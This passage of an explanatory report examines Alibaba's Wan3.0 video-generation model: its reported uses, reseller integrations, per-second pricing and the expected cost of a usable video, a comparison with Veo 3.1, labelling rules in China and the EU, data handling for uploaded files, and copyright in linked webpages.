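The harm a wrong chart does depends on who uses it. Colleagues in a meeting may question an odd total, but a manager who uses the chart to set next year's budget could waste a lot of money. The checker should compare all figures, units and labels with the spreadsheet, check that the bars are in proportion, and recalculate any percentages. At ten seconds per figure, checking a film with 34 figures, like Alibaba's sales demonstration, takes almost six minutes for each attempt.

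When a video summarizes a report, both the accuracy and the selection of facts need checking. A viewer told that revenue rose 12% would also want to know that profit halved because the company cut its prices. Before the video is made, someone who has read the report could list the facts a fair summary must include, then check the narration against the list.

### Uses reported since the public test

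Most of the uses Alibaba has reported differ from these four. *Alibaba Launches AI Video Generation-Model Wan3.0 With Enhanced Capabilities*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, cites the company as saying that people had used the model for short dramas, films, advertising, tourism promotion and music videos since 6 August. Advertising is on both lists, but Alibaba didn't specify which inputs people used, and an advertisement can start from a written prompt and a few photographs as easily as from slides.

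On the day of the launch, 电脑商情在线, a Chinese IT trade site, reported that Wan3.0 was already being used in large-scale production of short dramas, films and advertising. The public test had lasted only 18 days by then. Some studios may well have moved that fast, since a short drama needs many brief shots, but the article gives no figures for productions, companies or videos.

The same article relays praise from business users who took part in the test. They called the model stable, realistic and rich in visual texture. The examples are a 30-second car chase and a girl in a white veil beside water. The article names none of the users, and none of the praise concerns documents or webpages. The article also includes a slogan from Alibaba's publicity about giving every character a distinct face, so the testimonials probably came through Alibaba.

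The Next Web reports that Alibaba lists simulation training for self-driving vehicles and robots among the model's uses. It concludes that document input suits marketing and corporate communications departments better than filmmakers, and eWeek also includes training teams. These suggestions are reasonable, but they describe likely customers rather than actual ones.

### Companies that have added Wan3.0 to their products

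Several companies offer Wan3.0 inside their own services. At the launch, 凤凰网科技 named 麦芽 (for its service 跳跃视界), the online retailer JD (for its 灵境 platform) and Meitu, which makes photo and video apps. 电脑商情在线 lists four more platforms: Flova, Libtv, 巨日禄 and 海艺.

As on Morphic's platform, customers of other companies that offer Wan3.0 can't necessarily attach a file. AdGreetz, a video advertising company, describes Wan3.0 on its platform as a model for text and images, with an optional first and last frame. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives a sample request that generates a video of a kitten on a rooftop from text alone.

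The launch report doesn't say how JD's platform uses Wan3.0. An obvious use for webpage input would be to turn the retailer's product pages, which have names, prices and photographs, into short advertisements. A program could send each page's address and get back a video.

As of early December 2026, no customer had been publicly identified as regularly making videos from files or webpages. This is only weak evidence that few companies do so, because a firm has little reason to announce that it turned an internal slide deck into a video. Alibaba could settle the question by publishing the share of requests that contained a file or link, since every request labels its attachments.

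### Launch prices

Customers pay for each second of video, and the price doubles with each step up in resolution.

| Resolution | International price per second | Price in China per second | Price in China during the launch discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | $0.05 | ¥0.30 | ¥0.21 |
| 720p | $0.10 | ¥0.60 | ¥0.42 |
| 1080p | $0.20 | ¥1.20 | ¥0.84 |

The 30% discount on the standard version ran from 24 August to 23 September, so budgets for later videos should start from the full price. No change to the full price had been reported by early December, but customers should check the rate for their own account and region.

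Atlas Cloud noticed that the dollar and yuan prices don't match. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by eWeek's conversion of Alibaba's spending, ¥1.20 is roughly 18 cents, so international customers pay around 12% more than those in China.

The faster version, wan3.0-video-prime, costs more. Alibaba Cloud says it has the same capabilities as the standard version, so the extra money should buy a shorter wait rather than more accurate figures. Alibaba's description is a better guide than that of AdGreetz, which calls prime the higher-fidelity version.

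Resellers set their own prices. AdGreetz charges 26 cents a second at 1080p, 30% more than Alibaba's international price, so a 30-second clip costs $7.80 instead of $6.

EvoLink, another reseller, charges extra for reference video but not for attached documents, webpages, pictures or sound recordings. If the lamp company attaches a 10-second clip to show a camera movement and gets 20 seconds of new video, it pays for 30 seconds. When a customer lets the model choose the length, EvoLink first charges for the full 30 seconds and then refunds the difference.

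According to Alibaba Cloud, a video costs the same with or without sound. The company's usage record includes only successful results, which suggests that customers don't pay when a task fails. But any task that produces a video counts as successful, even if the video is an advertisement that shows the wrong price.

### What a usable video costs

A 30-second video at 1080p costs

30 × $0.20 = $6

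for one attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a usable video, the company needs 1/p attempts on average. With one usable video in four, the expected cost is

$6 / 0.25 = $24

before editing and review. The rate of one in four is only an assumption, because nobody has published a measured rate for Wan3.0 with business documents.

After four attempts, the company would still have a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of having no usable video. To have about a 90% chance of getting at least one, it would need to budget for eight attempts, or $48.

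Review can easily cost as much as generation. If g is the price of one attempt, r the cost of checking it and e the cost of the final edit, the expected total is

(g + r) / p + e

Suppose an employee who costs $36 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt. Then r is $6, and the total doubles to $48, plus editing. The employee can reject some attempts within seconds, for instance when the lamp changes shape. Videos that look good take longest to review because someone has to check every figure in them.

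Drafting at 480p, where a 30-second attempt costs $1.50, may reduce the total cost. If three drafts helped the company improve its prompt enough to raise the success rate from one in four to one in two, the expected generation cost would fall from $24 to $16.50, including the drafts. But the final version is a new video rather than a sharper copy of the draft, so the company has to check the figures in it again.

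All these calculations assume that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier failures. If a prompt requires a crowded chart that the model can't draw, ten more attempts may fail in the same way. Simplifying the chart or adding it with ordinary software would then make more sense.

### Comparison with Veo 3.1

The Next Web and eWeek both compared Wan3.0 with the standard tier of Google's Veo 3.1, which cost 40 cents a second in August. That rate looks twice as high as Wan3.0's, and Veo also makes shorter clips. Google's developer guide, *在 Gemini API 中使用 Veo 3.1 生成视频*, describes a model for eight-second videos, so covering 30 seconds takes four clips, which total 32 seconds and cost $12.80.

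Shorter clips have an advantage, because a user can replace one faulty clip and keep the other three. Suppose faults are equally likely at every moment and a 30-second clip is usable one time in four. The chance that an eight-second clip is usable is then

0.25^(8/30) = 0.69

and each clip needs about 1.45 attempts on average. Wan3.0 can make eight-second clips too, which allows a comparison on the same basis.

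| Method | One attempt at everything | Expected cost of a usable set |
|---|---|---|
| Wan3.0, one 30-second clip | $6.00 | $24.00 |
| Wan3.0, four eight-second clips | $6.40 | $9.26 |
| Veo 3.1, four eight-second clips | $12.80 | $18.53 |

With these assumptions, Veo 3.1 would cost less than a single long clip from Wan3.0, despite Veo's higher price per second. Wan3.0 would cost half as much as Veo if the company split the video in the same way. Splitting adds work, because the lamp, the voice and the music have to match across four clips, and someone has to join them. Reference images and an added soundtrack would help with the matching.

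The Veo guide lists text and up to three reference images as inputs for guiding a video, but not office files, so a company would have to type the facts from its slides into the prompt.

Some rivals are cheaper. On 20 August, Atlas Cloud listed Seedance 2.5, which can also make 30 seconds of video in one pass, from $0.134 a second. At that price, a 30-second attempt costs $4.02, or $16.08 per usable video if one in four is usable. Higher settings cost more, so the price difference at 1080p may be smaller. Even at the lowest price, Seedance would lose its advantage if only about one in six of its videos were usable, compared with one in four for Wan3.0.

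For a single advertisement, a difference of a few dollars is small compared with the cost of an employee's time. It matters more to a shop that wants a video for each of 10,000 products. At $24 per video, Wan3.0 would cost $240,000, and spending ten minutes checking each attempt would take more than 6,600 hours.

### Labelling AI-made video in China

Alibaba Cloud leaves Wan3.0's watermark off unless the user sets "watermark" to true. Companies that publish the videos may still have to label them.

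China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Wan3.0's public test. They require a visible label on the opening picture and in a suitable place around the video player. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata, which software can read but viewers don't see. The hidden label must identify the content as AI-made and include the service provider's name or code and a reference number.

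A national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and sets out the details. The height of the visible label's letters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels in a 1080p video. The label must stay on screen for at least two seconds, which is 40% of a clip of the default five seconds.

The Measures allow a provider to supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for one. The provider must first make the user's labelling duties clear in an agreement, and must keep records for at least six months. This exception may explain why the watermark is optional, because many business customers want to add their own labels. But Alibaba's API reference doesn't give that reason, and leaving the watermark setting unchanged may not count as asking for an unlabelled video.

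Anyone who posts the video on an online platform in China must separately declare that it is AI-made and use the platform's labelling function. Turning on Wan3.0's watermark doesn't replace that declaration. Alibaba's reference doesn't give the watermark's size, wording or duration, so a company should check whether the mark meets the standard.

If the lamp company adds a price with ordinary editing software and exports the film again, the software may drop the metadata. The Measures forbid people to remove or hide labels maliciously. Losing one by accident is different, but the company should still check the exported file.

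### Labelling in the European Union

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. They place some duties on the provider of an AI system and others on the business that uses it.

Alibaba, as the provider, must mark generated video in a form that software can detect. A visible watermark alone may not satisfy this rule, and the API reference doesn't describe any machine-readable mark. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to give providers more time for systems that were on the market before 2 August. Wan3.0's public test opened on 6 August, so the extra time shouldn't cover it.

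The business that uses the system must tell viewers when a video is a deepfake. The AI Act's definition extends beyond faked celebrities to generated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic video of a lamp the company sells could therefore count, even if the student shown using it doesn't exist.

A cartoon about Wang Wei probably wouldn't count as a deepfake, because no one would mistake it for real footage. An animated chart probably wouldn't either, although a realistic presenter beside it could change that. For evidently creative or fictional work, the AI Act accepts a disclosure that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

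Viewers must get the information clearly and by the time they first see the video, so a line in the closing credits would come too late. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people use the video in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A company that sells in both China and the EU could put a clear "AI-generated" label on the opening shot of every video, keep the metadata and declare the video as AI-generated when posting it. This would go beyond what EU law requires for some cartoons and charts, but the company would not have to decide each case separately.

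### What happens to uploaded company files

Atlas Cloud notes that when a business sends a document to a hosted model, the document leaves the business's own systems. It may be exposed even earlier, because anyone who obtains its web address can open it if nothing else protects it. A temporary address that expires soon after the request is safer.

Alibaba Cloud's API reference doesn't specify how long the company keeps customers' files or whether it may use them to train models. Alibaba deletes the finished video after 24 hours, but it may keep the slides longer. The task record includes the prompt, so any confidential figures typed there also stay on Alibaba's servers for at least 24 hours.

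The company's agreement with Alibaba Cloud has to fill these gaps. Before sending anything confidential, someone should find the clauses that answer the following questions:

- How long does Alibaba keep uploaded files, including backup copies?
- May it use them to train or improve its models?
- Which employees and subcontractors can open them?
- In which country does it store and process them?

The API reference lists separate addresses for Beijing, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. A German company could choose Frankfurt, but the address alone doesn't prove that every copy of the file stays in Germany. This matters most if a spreadsheet contains names or other personal data, because EU and Chinese law both restrict sending such data abroad.

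A customer who goes through a reseller gives the file to two companies and needs to check both sets of terms. The terms for Alibaba's consumer apps may also differ from those for its business service, so an employee who tests a slide deck in the Qwen app may accept terms that the legal department has not seen.

The simplest way to protect confidential information is to send less of it, because Alibaba receives the whole file even if the video uses only three facts from it. A new two-page document with those facts carries less risk than a 20-slide deck with speaker notes or a workbook with hidden sheets. Confidentiality matters less for an advertisement, since nearly everything in the file will soon be public. But a company without clear contract terms would do better to make a video about unreleased sales figures using software on its own computers.

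### Rights in someone else's webpage

Alibaba Cloud requires linked pages to be public, but this is a technical condition and doesn't give the user permission to turn a page into a video.

Alibaba's cartoon about the poet Wang Wei uses an article from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by another company. Wang Wei died more than 1,200 years ago, so copyright no longer protects his poems, but it may protect the encyclopedia's newer text and pictures.

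Copyright generally protects the way someone expresses facts, not the facts themselves. A cartoon that gives the poet's birthplace and profession in new words should raise few copyright problems. The video's maker is more likely to need permission if a narrator reads the article's sentences aloud or a scene closely follows one of its illustrations. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to authorise adaptations of their work, including film versions.

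Place and purpose also matter. China's Copyright Law lets teachers adapt published works for classroom teaching under certain conditions, but doesn't let them publish the result. So a teacher who shows the cartoon to first-graders has a stronger legal position than a company that posts it online to sell lessons. EU law allows the use of software to copy and analyse lawfully accessible pages unless the owner has reserved that right, but this exception doesn't cover publishing an adaptation.

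Before publishing the video, users should check it for sentences, pictures, characters and logos copied from the page. Logos also raise a trademark question, because a competitor's logo in an advertisement could suggest that the competitor endorses the product.

The rules differ widely for the three tourism and history pages in Runware's guide. NASA's own text and photographs are generally free of copyright in the United States, although NASA restricts the use of its logo. The Eiffel Tower's operating company asks professional users to get permission for images of the tower's night-time lighting, and Runware's prompt includes a request for the evening light show.

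Even a company's own website may contain material the company doesn't fully control. A photographer may have licensed the lamp pictures for the online shop but not for video advertisements, and customers own the reviews they wrote. Before submitting the link, the company should check those licences or make a page with only its own text and pictures.
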